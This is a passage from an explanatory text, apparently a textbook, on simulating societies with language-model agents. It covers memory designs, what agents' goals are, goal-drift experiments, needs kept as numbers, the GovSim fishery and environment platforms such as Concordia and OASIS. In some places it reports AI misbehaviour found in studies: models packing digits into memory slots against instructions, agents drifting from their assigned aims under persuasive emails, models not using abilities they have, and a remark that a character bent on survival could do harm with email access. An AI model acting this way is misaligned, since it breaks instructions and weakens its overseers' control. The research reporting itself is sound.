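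|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless | 0.833 | 0.623 | 0.536 | 0.200 | 0.166 |
| Cumulative | 1.005 | 0.944 | 0.835 | 0.146 | 0.136 |
| Window | 0.951 | 0.889 | 0.775 | 0.192 | 0.148 |
| Retrieval | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.750 | 0.241 | 0.186 |
| Surprise | 0.971 | 0.926 | 0.806 | 0.186 | 0.139 |

The scores in the last two columns, however, hardly improve. They measure how far the agent's probabilities are from the human ones, with 0 for a perfect match.

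### More predictable, not more human

The two measures differ because the score also rewards predictability. Before rescaling, its expected value is

score = −(entropy of the agent's choices) − (divergence from human choices),

where entropy measures how unpredictable the choices are. Suppose 70 percent of people choose A in some situation and 30 percent choose B. An agent that also chooses A 70 percent of the time matches them perfectly, with a divergence of 0. Its expected score is 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.61. An agent that always chooses A scores ln 0.7 = −0.36, which is better, although it never does what 30 percent of people do.

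With the full history, DeepSeek's score before rescaling rose by 0.228, of which 0.174 came from more predictable choices and 0.054 from a smaller divergence. For the cumulative, window and surprise designs, predictability accounted for 76 to 95 percent of the gain in DeepSeek and Qwen. With retrieval, the divergence increased. None of the changes in divergence relative to the stateless agent was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI's interface did not return the probabilities needed to calculate the divergence for GPT-5.6 Luna.

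Simple strategies show the same weakness in the human-likeness score. An agent that repeats the best single action throughout a task scores at least as well as real people in 17 of 20 tasks. In the N-back letter task, participants say whether each letter matches the one a few places earlier. Without memory, GPT-5.6 Luna answered "no match" 96.3 percent of the time and got a better human-likeness score than people did. With the full history, its accuracy, averaged over matches and non-matches, rose from 49.7 to 77.5 percent, but its human-likeness score fell.

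Agents also repeated themselves over whole runs. In one game, players open two doors in turn to reach resources whose prices change from round to round. GPT-5.6 Luna with full history repeated its first choice of door in 95.8 percent of rounds, compared with about 50 percent for the network trained on people. Its human-likeness score for this game was 1.249, well above that of real people. When the goal had been reversed, people repeated their choice after a rewarded round only 25 percent of the time, while DeepSeek with any kind of memory and GPT-5.6 Luna with most kinds did so 81 to 99 percent of the time.

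Cao and colleagues checked 44 such features of behaviour in nine tasks. By the networks' estimates, the agents were within the human range 53 percent of the time without memory and 34 percent with the full history. The other designs were in between. Some faults were unrelated to memory. People attempted about 37 pumps per balloon, while the agents averaged between 1.5 and 5.3 in every configuration.

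Memory did produce some behaviour that is impossible without it. In the door game, people are slightly more likely to repeat a first choice that paid off. Stateless agents showed almost none of this effect, while agents with full history showed it at about the human level. In the 17 tasks with a best answer, memory also raised the share of optimal choices by an average of 7.5 percentage points. So an agent may need memory to learn from experience at all, but with memory it tends to settle into a habit more firmly than people do.

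The same study compared replay with closed-loop testing on four tasks, using replayed histories from the networks trained on human data. The models chose differently from the record about half the time, so the two tests soon put them in different situations. The best memory design differed between the tests in four of the eight combinations of task and model. Memory raised the score by 0.389 in replay and 0.265 in the closed loop, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

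In 31 of the 32 pairs of average scores, the agent scored higher in the closed loop than in replay. This is compatible with the idea that replay hides errors, because the networks take the history into account. When an agent keeps repeating itself, they predict more repetition and give it a high probability. A researcher who looks only at this kind of score can therefore miss the repetition even in a proper closed loop.

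The results are less certain when an agent reaches a situation that people rarely did, because the networks must extrapolate and nobody has checked them by asking people to continue from there. The models answered without extended reasoning, and their prompts contained instructions but no persona, so an agent playing Ruth might behave differently. The original experiments with people also used pictures and time pressure, which the text versions lack.

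### The same history, opposite effects

MindGym tests one agent at a time, but the effect of memory can be much larger in a group. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 agents on a plane where distance represents social closeness. At each of 500 steps, the agents moved and played the Prisoner's Dilemma with everyone nearby. In this game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but two cooperators do better than two defectors. Nearer neighbours counted for more, and the agents' only instruction was to maximise their total payoff. Each agent also had scores for five personality traits.

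Hishiki and colleagues varied how many past encounters with each neighbour an agent could see. The table shows the share of agents that cooperated, averaged over ten runs.

| Encounters remembered | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 28% |
| 1 | 26% | 56% |
| 2 | 14% | 63% |
| 3 | 8% | 77% |

With no memory, the Gemini agents formed a large, stable cluster of cooperators. Remembering a single encounter destroyed the cluster, even though agents without memory could already see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating. The memory mainly added a record of what the agent had gained or lost in the encounter. With three remembered encounters, the agents scattered and nearly all defected. The Gemma agents instead formed dense clusters of cooperators as memory grew.

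To find out why, Hishiki and colleagues had a separate program rate the tone of the agents' explanations from −1 to +1, using only sentences with words such as "past" or "previous". Gemini's average fell from about +0.85 without memory to −0.45 with memory of three encounters, while Gemma's rose from about −0.65 towards neutral. The researchers conclude that the models interpret the same kind of history differently, Gemini as a reason for caution and Gemma as a basis for trust.

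Part of this difference could be a result of the group's behaviour rather than its cause, since agents surrounded by defectors have more bad experiences to write about. The opposite trends were still present, though weaker, in the first 30 steps, which supports the explanation. But the ratings also differed greatly when the agents had no history to interpret, so the ratings partly measure each model's general tone. Hishiki and colleagues suspect that safety training made Gemini more cautious, but this comparison cannot confirm it because the two models also differ in size, architecture and training data.

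Both models are now old, and three encounters is a short memory. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested much longer histories, using seven models, four games of this type, nine memory lengths and 500 rounds per game. It reports that more memory often harmed cooperation because agents became less forgiving and more defensive, though there were exceptions. Harm seems to be the more common result, but a researcher cannot assume it for a particular model and game.

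The agents that behave most like people are not necessarily the most or the least cooperative. Human cooperation was unstable in earlier experiments on the same kind of plane, and Hishiki and colleagues see the closest resemblance in the Gemini agents that remembered one encounter, whose clusters formed, collapsed and formed again. This shows that one memory setting produced a human-like pattern in this model, not that people remember only one encounter.

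### How people forget

An agent with full history remembers far more than a person would. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people and nine models on ten memory tasks. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model could repeat 20, the longest sequence tested. After reading a passage for three minutes, people answered about 7 of 10 questions correctly, while the models nearly always got all 10.

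Telling a model to imitate a person with limited memory made little difference in most tasks. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 still repeated all 20 digits. Examples of real participants' answers helped GPT-5.4 when they came from the same task, but not from a different memory task. So a line in Ruth's persona about her poor memory would probably not be enough.

Wang and colleagues had more success with a program that restricts what the model can see. The model reads the material, writes notes in four labelled slots, and then answers from the notes alone. There are four slots because people are estimated to hold about four chunks of information in mind at once. The program brought scores closer to people's in most cases, and it worked better than a free-form summary in the two models used for that comparison.

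However, the same four slots affected models very differently. On the digit task, Llama 3.3 70B fell to 7 digits, almost exactly the human average. GPT-5.4 still managed 19 and Claude Opus 4.6 managed all 20, presumably by packing long runs of digits into a slot, which the instructions forbade. The much smaller Llama 3 8B scored 0. Limiting the number of slots does not limit the amount of information if a model can put any amount in each.

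Even when models forgot about as much as people, they made different kinds of mistakes. Models told to imitate human memory gave the right number of digits in 87 percent of their wrong answers, compared with 55 percent for people. These models typically changed a digit or two in the middle, while the four-slot program often cut off the end. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the imitating models and 94 percent for the four-slot program.

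People also distort what they remember. In a 1932 study by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, English readers who retold an unfamiliar Native American story gradually made it more conventional. The simulated residents in Generative Agents sometimes added details too. One described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, which was written by the eighteenth-century economist of the same name. Both Bartlett's readers and the agent filled in from general knowledge, but a real neighbour would be unlikely to make that mistake.

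More humanlike forgetting may be useful even if it is imperfect. Wang and colleagues wrote several versions of short biographies, some with repeated facts or irrelevant details, and measured how much 100 people remembered. They then tested whether simulations could predict which of two documents people would remember better. Their best simulation, Llama 3 8B with four slots, was right about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For most of the other models, the slots improved predictions less or not at all.

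### Choosing a memory length

A researcher who simulates the rent strike has to choose how much Ruth remembers, and any choice will influence the result. *The PIMMUR Principles* counts missing memory as a flaw in a simulation, but adding memory only makes the agent's past available to the model, which may use it differently from the way people do.

The design of an agent's memory should start from the events that matter to the process being simulated, not from a number of entries. A window of six records covers six card draws in MindGym, which take a person perhaps a minute. If Ruth has three encounters a day, the same window covers two days. The landlord's letter from day 5, offering to halve her rent increase, has dropped out of it by day 10, though a real tenant would probably remember the offer. The letter may also work better as an object in Ruth's flat that she can reread, like the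 pledge on the noticeboard, than as a memory.

For ordinary encounters, a window of recent records in their original order is a reasonable first choice. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the window achieved 79 percent of the full history's gain in score with 9 percent of the input tokens. It also diverged less from human choices than retrieval did with the same number of records. However, their retrieval compared only words, so this result may not apply to methods like that of Generative Agents, which compare meanings and consider importance. Because most of the gain in score was predictability, the reduction in tokens is a better reason to choose the window than the score.

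The researcher should then repeat the simulation with several memory lengths and at least two models, because a setting that works for one model may fail for another, as it did with the Gemini and Gemma agents. She should compare whole runs with human data where she can, including how often people change their minds and how much they differ from one another. If the simulated tenants win their strike when they remember two days and lose when they remember ten, she cannot report either result as a prediction until she has evidence of what real tenants remember and how it affects them.

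## In what sense does an agent have goals?

Ruth's stated aim in the simulated building is to keep the flat and stay on good terms with the neighbours. Suppose she accepts the landlord's offer on day 10, and the researcher writes that Ruth wanted to avoid a conflict with him. Her prompt doesn't mention such a wish. The explanation may still be good, but it is unclear what in the system it refers to, because people use "goal" for at least four different things.

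| What people call a goal | Where it is | In Ruth's case | What happens to it when the prompt changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aim in the prompt | A line of text | "Keep the flat" | It goes when the line goes, unless traces remain in the memory |
| A tendency left by training | The model's weights | Agreeing with whoever writes to her | It stays, though instructions can mask it |
| A need kept as a number | A variable in the program | A stress score that rises with each letter | It stays, but matters only if the code acts on it or puts it into the prompt |
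| An aim that an observer attributes | The observer's explanation | "She avoids conflict" | It lasts as long as it still predicts what she does |

A researcher can often separate these by changing one thing at a time, such as deleting the line about the flat, setting the stress score to zero, or running the same prompt on another model. If Ruth gives in to the landlord whatever aim the researcher writes, but not when a different model plays her, the tendency probably came from the first model's training. The attributed aim summarises what the other three produce together, so it isn't an alternative to them.

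### Playing a character

Some writers think that a language model has no aims of its own. In the 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus compared a text-prediction model to the laws of physics. The laws determine how everything moves, including people with goals, but have no goals themselves. In the same way, a model can write both sides of an argument without preferring either. Janus called the model a simulator and its characters simulacra.

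Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds made a related argument about chatbots in "Role play with large language models" (2023). Their example was twenty questions, in which the chatbot supposedly thinks of an object and the user tries to guess it. If the user gives up and regenerates the answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies, because it never settled on one. Similarly, if Ruth tells Dennis that she has a private reason for staying in the flat, she has no particular reason until the model writes one. One continuation might reveal a sick mother and another a love of the view.

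The usual reply is that, for the purpose of prediction, a system has a goal if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points and finds another route when something blocks the first. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having goals. Shanahan and colleagues partly agree, because a chatbot that merely plays a character determined to survive could still do real harm if it had access to email or a bank account.

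The two views can both be right, because one is about the model and the other is about the whole system, including its prompt and loop. But they disagree about what should happen when the researcher changes the character. If the model is only playing parts, the agent's aims should change completely. However, janus was writing mainly about models trained only to predict text, and developers now train models further to be helpful and harmless. Tendencies from that training can show up in any character, as they did when digital twins were too calculating in economic games.

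Behaviour alone may not settle what a system's goal is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B move through mazes, one step at a time, to a marked square. Rotating or mirroring the maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the square in every run. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves went towards the key. This behaviour could reflect either a second goal of collecting keys or a habit learned from text about games. Arghal and colleagues also decoded the model's internal activity and found a rough map of the agent's position and the target, which is better evidence that the system represents its goal than its movements alone.

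### How hard does an agent try?

An agent that fails to reach its aim may lack the ability, or it may not use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness so as to separate the two:

goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random actions) / (best result the model's abilities allow − result of random actions)

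In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement had a random error, so a careful builder would measure each block several times. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model's measuring skills would allow 17.5 centimetres but its towers average 17, it has gained 2 of a possible 2.5 centimetres over random choice, and its goal-directedness is 2/2.5 = 0.8. Everitt and colleagues tested the skills separately to find out what height they would allow, for instance by asking only for the height of one block.

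They tested eight models from three companies. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks, and every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure again, and started building without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap. The models' ranking was roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that effort depends partly on training.

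These models date from 2025 or earlier, and stacking blocks is very different from social life, but the distinction still matters for Ruth. If she misses the deadline for the landlord's offer, a researcher might conclude that tenants like her don't care about the money, when the model could have checked the date but didn't. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also train models to keep answers short, which discourages careful measurement. A low score for the aim in the prompt may therefore reflect a competing tendency from training.

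### Does the aim last?

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the aim it started with. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it by making models the managers of a simulated investment fund. The prompt set one aim, either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and the available stocks served one or the other. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agents received news and emails that favoured the opposite aim but never ordered them to change. The drift score is how much less of the budget went to stocks that served the original aim than in a run without this pressure. If the share is 80 percent without the pressure and 60 percent with it, the score is 0.2.

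All four models drifted when the prompt stated the aim plainly. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the aim was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly. Emails worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for example by arguing that higher profits would help pensioners. This looks like a conflict between a trained tendency and an aim in the prompt. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports a similar conflict in software work, where agents dropped instructions that conflicted with security or privacy more readily than instructions that protected them.

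Arike and colleagues also had agents pursue a temporary aim before returning to the main one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned almost perfectly even after 64 quarters, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers replaced the first phase with one repeated token of the same total length, so the length of the text was not the main reason. When they replaced the agent's earlier responses with random strings, drift increased with the number of such examples. The agents seem to have continued the pattern in the earlier text, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

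Newer models resist the emails much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the profit version with a firmer prompt, and every model except the old GPT-4o mini stayed at or near zero drift for all 30 quarters. But when newer models took over a fund after GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal, several continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of this test.

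In another test, Menon and colleagues had an agent pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the original prompt to demand low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently failed to switch. The emails now contained arguments for profit, which may have contributed, but the record of the agent's past actions also still reflected the old aim. Suppose the researcher changes Ruth's aim on day 8 because Ruth has found a job in another town. If Ruth keeps fighting for the flat, she may seem attached to her home, although the model is only continuing a week of similar entries.

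Drift is a fault for a company that runs an investment fund, but it may not be for a social scientist, because people do change their minds when colleagues write to them thirty times. Chen and colleagues criticize designers for fixing simulated agents' objectives in advance, and want agents that can revise their roles and values. A tenant who never wavers could be as unrealistic as one who agrees with every letter. Neither drift study compared its agents with human fund managers, so the scores measure how closely the agents followed the prompt, not how realistic they were.

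### Hunger and energy as numbers

Some simulators give agents needs that the program tracks. AgentSociety keeps scores for needs such as food, rest, safety and company, based on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. The scores fall over time, and a low score leads the agent to plan a way to raise it.

These needs remain when the persona changes, but the designer chooses how they work. Suppose a food score starts at 0.9, loses 0.1 an hour and triggers a meal at 0.2. The agent then eats every seven hours, or every three and a half if the score falls twice as fast. A city full of such agents would have regular mealtimes because of the designer's settings, so the researcher could not present them as a discovery.

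*The Energy Society* combines a number of this kind with an aim in the prompt. Five agents, each running on a different small model, live through up to 30 rounds. Every token they generate costs energy:

cost = 0.015 × number of tokens × √(model size in billions of parameters)

A model of size 4 uses about 30 units of energy per thousand tokens, and a model of size 9 uses about 45. Agents gain 200, 500 or 800 units by answering easy, medium or hard exam questions. An agent whose energy reaches zero stops, and only a donation can restart it. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its own energy in the competitive version and the total energy of all agents in the cooperative version. They ran each version five times.

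| | Own energy | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that were donations, by agent | 0% for all five | 29%, 3%, 9%, 13% and 0% |
| Average rounds active: most generous agent | 30.0 | 23.8 |
| Average rounds active: the two largest models | 14.0 and 5.2 | 19.2 and 10.4 |

The most generous agent never ran out of energy in the competitive version but did so in two of the five cooperative runs. Its donations helped keep alive two larger models that used more energy than they earned. This apparent self-sacrifice followed from an instruction to maximise only the group's total, and it also depended on the energy penalty for larger models. In runs without that penalty, no agent ran out of energy or donated under either instruction.

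Selfish instructions did not make the agents especially destructive. They could pay 10 units to spoil a job for everyone, but only one agent did, four times in total and only in the competitive version. Sabotage also used up the agent's turn, so the agents may have avoided it as much out of self-interest as out of reluctance to harm others. The experiment used small models and had only five runs, so it is better evidence that one sentence can change behaviour than of how large the change would be in other settings.

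The prompt also includes an instruction that survival is the agents' main motivation. The energy score is not a drive by itself, and without that instruction the model might treat a low score like any other number.

### One lake, three instructions

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishery version, the resource is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish population collapses. From a full lake, the group can catch 50 tons a month (10 tons per agent) indefinitely.

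The margin for error is small. If one fisher takes 11 tons in the first month and everyone takes 10 from then on, the lake starts the next six months with 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36 tons. They empty it in month 7. The shortfall doubles each month, so the group has to notice it and cut back.

Now suppose that a researcher gives the same model three different instructions, with the same lake and no conversation. The catches are invented.

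| Instruction | Source of the motive | Catch per fisher each month | Result | Total per fisher after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Maximise your income" | The prompt | 12 tons | Lake empty in month 3 | 32 tons |
| "Act as a villager who fishes here" | What the model learned about villagers | 8 tons | Lake full every month | 96 tons |
| Only the rules and the question | Training in general, perhaps the habit of solving exercises | 10 tons | Lake full every month | 120 tons |

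The fishers told to maximise income end up with the least. If the researcher adds "in the long run", they may also take 10 tons, making them indistinguishable from the fishers with no stated aim. Announcing that this is the last month could reveal the difference. Income maximisers should take everything, 20 tons each, while a villager might leave fish for the next generation. A model with no stated aim might repeat its earlier calculation and take 10 tons again.

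A sentence in GovSim's prompt gives each fisherman the aim of getting the best income he can "in the long run". Piatti and colleagues designed the instructions to avoid steering the models towards greed or cooperation. The sentence is fairly neutral between the two, but it still gives the fishermen a motive. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) kept it almost word for word.

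In results from 2024, which are now dated, the best of 15 models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53 percent of runs, averaged over the fishery and two similar games. Many others used it up in the first month. Inability explains much of this apparent greed. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in all five fishery runs and in none of the five where the agents were shepherds sharing a pasture, although the arithmetic and the aim were equivalent. Adding a sentence that gave the agents no new aim, only a calculation of what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, lengthened survival by four months on average.

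Even an example in the prompt may have affected how much the agents caught. To explain the rules, Piatti and colleagues described a month in which five fishermen catch 30 tons in total, or 6 each. GPT-4o's fishers averaged 5.9 tons each a month, far below the 10 they could have caught sustainably. GPT-4 Turbo's fishers averaged 9.1, so the match with the example may be a coincidence, but a researcher would need to change the example and rerun the simulation before attributing GPT-4o's restraint to caution.

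*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) used eight newer models in a harsher version of the fishery. Each agent needed 7 tons a month to survive, and agents could write and vote on laws. In the worst case, the lake yielded only 28 tons a month for five agents who needed 35. In a separate test, agents voted on one fixed law that would permanently remove a named member, sometimes the voter. Some prompts also included a short note. Under the worst scarcity, agents approved their own removal in 34 percent of votes without a note, 91 percent with a note about duty to the community, and 2.5 percent with a note about self-interest.

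Rehm concludes that there is almost no stable disposition to discover. This conclusion is convincing for self-sacrifice, but some patterns persisted across prompts. Averaged over all levels of scarcity, the note about duty raised agents' approval of their own removal by 36 percentage points and their approval of a peer's removal by only 6. Without a note, agents accepted their own removal in only 4 percent of votes when fish were plentiful and the sacrifice would have saved nobody.

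The same instruction can also mean different things to different models. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), groups of small models often survived longer when told to be selfish, while those told to be altruistic sometimes caught so little that they starved. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), Willis, Zhao and colleagues asked three models for strategies in a resource game and two other social dilemmas, using words such as "altruistic" or "selfish". Gemini's altruistic and selfish strategies differed least. They then let simulated users copy whoever earned more, and in larger groups the selfish strategies took over. Because they state both the instructions and the copying rule, readers can see that the result is about which of the supplied motives spreads, not how selfish people are.

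A researcher has to identify where an agent's motive came from before presenting a simulation's outcome as a finding about people. If the motive came from the prompt, the simulation can show what follows from it, but the researcher needs separate evidence that real fishers have that motive. If it came from training, the result may change with the next model. If it came from a decay rate in the code, the researcher needs evidence for that rate.

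### Beliefs as well as aims

People with the same aim can act differently because they believe different things. Ruth, who wants to keep her flat, withholds her rent if she thinks rent strikes usually succeed, but pays if she thinks the landlord will evict strikers. The 2025 position paper "Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought", by Chance Jiajie Li and colleagues, argues that agents therefore need beliefs a researcher can trace as well as plausible behaviour. This requires a record of which belief led to which conclusion and what would change it.

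The argument matters most for policy. Suppose two tenants pay their rent during a rent strike, one because she fears eviction and the other because she thinks the rent is fair. A ban on evicting strikers should affect only the first. A simulation that matched both tenants' choices but had no information about their reasons could not predict this. Li and colleagues propose storing an agent's beliefs as a structure of causes and effects, a design they call GenMinds. They would test whether researchers can trace the agent's reasoning, whether it fits the person's background, and whether it changes consistently when someone intervenes.

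Asking a model for its reasons is an unreliable way to identify its goals. In Rehm's experiment, agents reported an ethical concern on more than 90 percent of ballots under every note, while their votes ranged from near-refusal to near-unanimous consent. Self-reports can still be informative. When Arike and colleagues asked their fund-manager agents at the end what goal they were pursuing, the models that had drifted most were the most likely to name the wrong one.

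A stored belief, like a stated one, may have no effect on the model's choices. The researcher can check by changing only Ruth's belief about evictions and rerunning day 10 many times. If she withholds the rent just as often as before, the belief does not affect her decision.

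## What does the environment contribute to a simulation?

Ruth's belief about evictions depends partly on what reaches her. If the landlord's threat is in Dennis's letterbox and Dennis tells nobody, it can't affect her decision, however realistic her persona and memory are. In any simulation, the environment determines who sees what, who acts when, which actions exist and what those actions change. If a researcher doesn't consider one of these, the software still applies some rule, such as showing every message to everyone.

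### One time step

In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Yiming Li and Dacheng Tao represent each of these decisions separately in a formal definition. As in the agent loop, e is the state of the environment, and m, o and a are an agent's memory, observation and action, but here m also includes beliefs and preferences. The subscript i identifies the agent, and g is the network that connects the agents. The table covers one evening in Ruth's building and omits the term for outside events, such as a new law.

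| Step | Rule | Day 6 in Ruth's building |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | All observations are draws from Vis(e, g) | Ruth sees the noticeboard and her own post, but not the threat in Dennis's letterbox |
| Scheduling | The active agents are Sch(e, g) | Ruth and nine other tenants are at home and can act |
| Action | aᵢ is a draw from Pᵢ(oᵢ, mᵢ) | The model has Ruth sign the pledge |
| Mental update | The new mᵢ is Uᵢ(mᵢ, oᵢ, aᵢ, e, g) | The program adds the pledge to her memory |
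| Transition | The new e and g are draws from Tr(e, g, all actions) | The number of pledges rises by one, and Ruth joins the strikers' group chat |

The definition gives each agent a reward function, but none of the five steps applies it. So if strikers lose a discount, the researcher has to build that loss into the transition or into what the tenants see. Under the definition, the mental update can also draw on the whole environment, so a carelessly written program could copy Dennis's letter into Ruth's memory even though the visibility rule had hidden it from her.

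Before the simulation starts, the researcher decides who exists, who knows whom and who knows what. Li and Tao warn against drawing each trait separately from population statistics, which can produce implausible people, such as a 22-year-old who has rented the same flat for nineteen years. They also distinguish available information from information people are aware of. If the researcher writes the strike plan into every tenant's prompt, all 24 households know about it at once.

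### The order of moves

Scheduling can matter as much as visibility. Suppose again that a hundred tenants in Granovetter's threshold model have thresholds from 0 to 99, and that each can see the current number of strikers and decides once a day whether to join them.

| Schedule | Strikers after 10 days |
|---|---|
| Everyone decides at the same moment | 10 |
| One after another, most willing first | 100, all on the first day |
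| One after another, least willing first | 10 |
| One after another, in a new random order each day | About 17 on average |

The tenants and their thresholds are the same in all four cases. Li and Tao therefore treat the schedule as part of the model rather than an engineering detail. Many simulators run their agents in a fixed order or in batches, but people may receive several messages between decisions and act at very different speeds.

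### Three ways to build an environment

Designs differ mainly in how much of the environment the programmer writes down.

| | Agents that only talk | A language model as game master | A coded platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees what | Everyone sees the whole public conversation | The game master judges who noticed an event | A recommender selects posts for each agent |
| Who acts when | Fixed turns | An order set by the designer or the game master | A clock activates agents at random, more often at busy hours |
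| Which actions exist | Speaking | Anything an agent can describe | A fixed list |
| What actions change | The transcript | Whatever the game master decides, within any coded limits | Entries in a database |

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) uses the talking design. Two, three or five agents speak in turn for ten rounds, and each has a goal that the others can't see. This takes little programming, and agents can put almost any social act into words. But the words may not show whether the act has happened. If Ruth says "I'm slipping the cheque under his door", she may have paid her rent or only talked about it. The design also has no private asides, which removes most of the ways a secret could spread through the building and makes it hard to study how one does.

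A game master can settle whether Ruth has paid. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, took the idea from games such as Dungeons and Dragons, where one player runs the world and the others each play a character. In their software library, Concordia, an agent describes what it is trying to do. The game master, which also runs on a language model, then writes a statement of what happened:

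event = a draw from p(· | state of the world, attempted action)

The game master then updates the state and writes an observation for each agent that it judges to have noticed what happened. The researcher can also have it track "grounded variables", such as money or votes. If Ruth tries to pay 900 pounds but has only 600, the game master can reject the payment.

The advantage is that programmers don't have to foresee every action. If Ruth's neighbours decide to pay their rent into a blocked account, the game master can determine what follows, even if no programmer planned for it. However, the reasons for its decisions are as hard to inspect as the reasons for the agents' actions. For example, whether Dennis overhears a conversation on the stairs may depend on how the model happened to describe the stairs.

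*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a redesign that lets researchers limit this freedom. The game master consists of interchangeable parts, some ordinary code and others calls to a model. Researchers can also choose whether agents act simultaneously, in turn or each on its own schedule. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) uses Concordia in this stricter way, with a game master that keeps free-text actions within the fixed stages of a laboratory experiment.

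The redesign paper distinguishes users who want a good story from those who want a realistic projection from starting conditions. This difference matters especially for the game master. A rent strike that fizzles out because people forget about it makes a poor story, and a model trained on many stories may be less likely to narrate that outcome. Researchers can test this conjecture by replacing some of the game master's rulings with coded rules and comparing the results.

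### OASIS

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known coded platform, imitates the social networks X and Reddit. It stores users, posts and follower links in a database. Agents can take 21 actions, including posting, following, muting and doing nothing. Each step represents three minutes, and each agent has a separate probability of being active for each hour of the day. In the X version, the recommender shows each agent popular posts from accounts it follows and posts from strangers that match its interests.

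The Reddit version ranks posts by a "hot score". If u is the number of likes, d the number of dislikes and t the post's date in seconds since December 2005, the score is

h = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) × t / 45,000

For posts with more likes than dislikes, being 12.5 hours newer counts as much as having ten times the lead in likes. A single dislike on a new post makes the second term a very large negative number, so the post ranks below every post with more likes than dislikes.

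This affects how to interpret OASIS's test of herding, in which Yang and colleagues gave some comments an initial like or dislike. Agents then rated the disliked comments much lower than people had in the original experiment. Yang and colleagues attributed this to the agents' stronger tendency to follow others. But if the ranking also determined which comments the agents saw, some of the difference could have arisen because few agents saw the disliked ones.

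Yang and colleagues also tested the environment against 198 real cascades, each a post spread by 100 to 700 users. The simulated cascades followed the real ones with an error of about 30 percent. They reached about the right number of users, but the chains of reposts were too short, probably because the recommender and the user profiles were too simple. Removing the recommender greatly reduced the spread. Keeping every agent active all the time, rather than only at the hours when the real users posted, also made the results less accurate. The language model was the same throughout, so these differences came from which posts the agents saw and when they were active.

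A coded platform makes such tests easy, and it can run on a large scale. In its largest run, OASIS had a million ordinary agents and 196 with many followers, and took up to a week on 24 graphics processors. Posts related to four invented news stories outnumbered posts related to four true ones. But, as van Duijn and colleagues note, not all agents are active all the time, and not every action calls the language model. Ordinary agents in this run had a 1 percent chance of being active in each of 60 steps. At that rate, about 55 percent of them (0.99⁶⁰) never did anything. The run also covered only three hours of simulated time. The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of how much behaviour a simulation contains.

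### A platform limits a rumour

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a platform could slow a false rumour by showing it to fewer people. She could add a sentence to every agent's prompt, such as "The platform is limiting the spread of this rumour." Or she could leave the prompts unchanged and have the recommender drop half of the rumour's deliveries.

If each share puts the rumour into 20 feeds and a reader shares it with probability 0.08, each share leads to 20 × 0.08 = 1.6 more on average, and the rumour grows. The other rows in the table use invented reactions to the sentence. The figures in the last column start from one share and don't account for the rumour eventually running out of new readers.

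| What the researcher changes | Feeds per share | Chance that a reader shares | New shares per share | Shares in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 0.08 | 1.6 | 10.5 |
| The recommender only | 10 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| The prompt only, and agents take it as a warning | 20 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| The prompt only, and agents ignore it | 20 | 0.08 | 1.6 | 10.5 |
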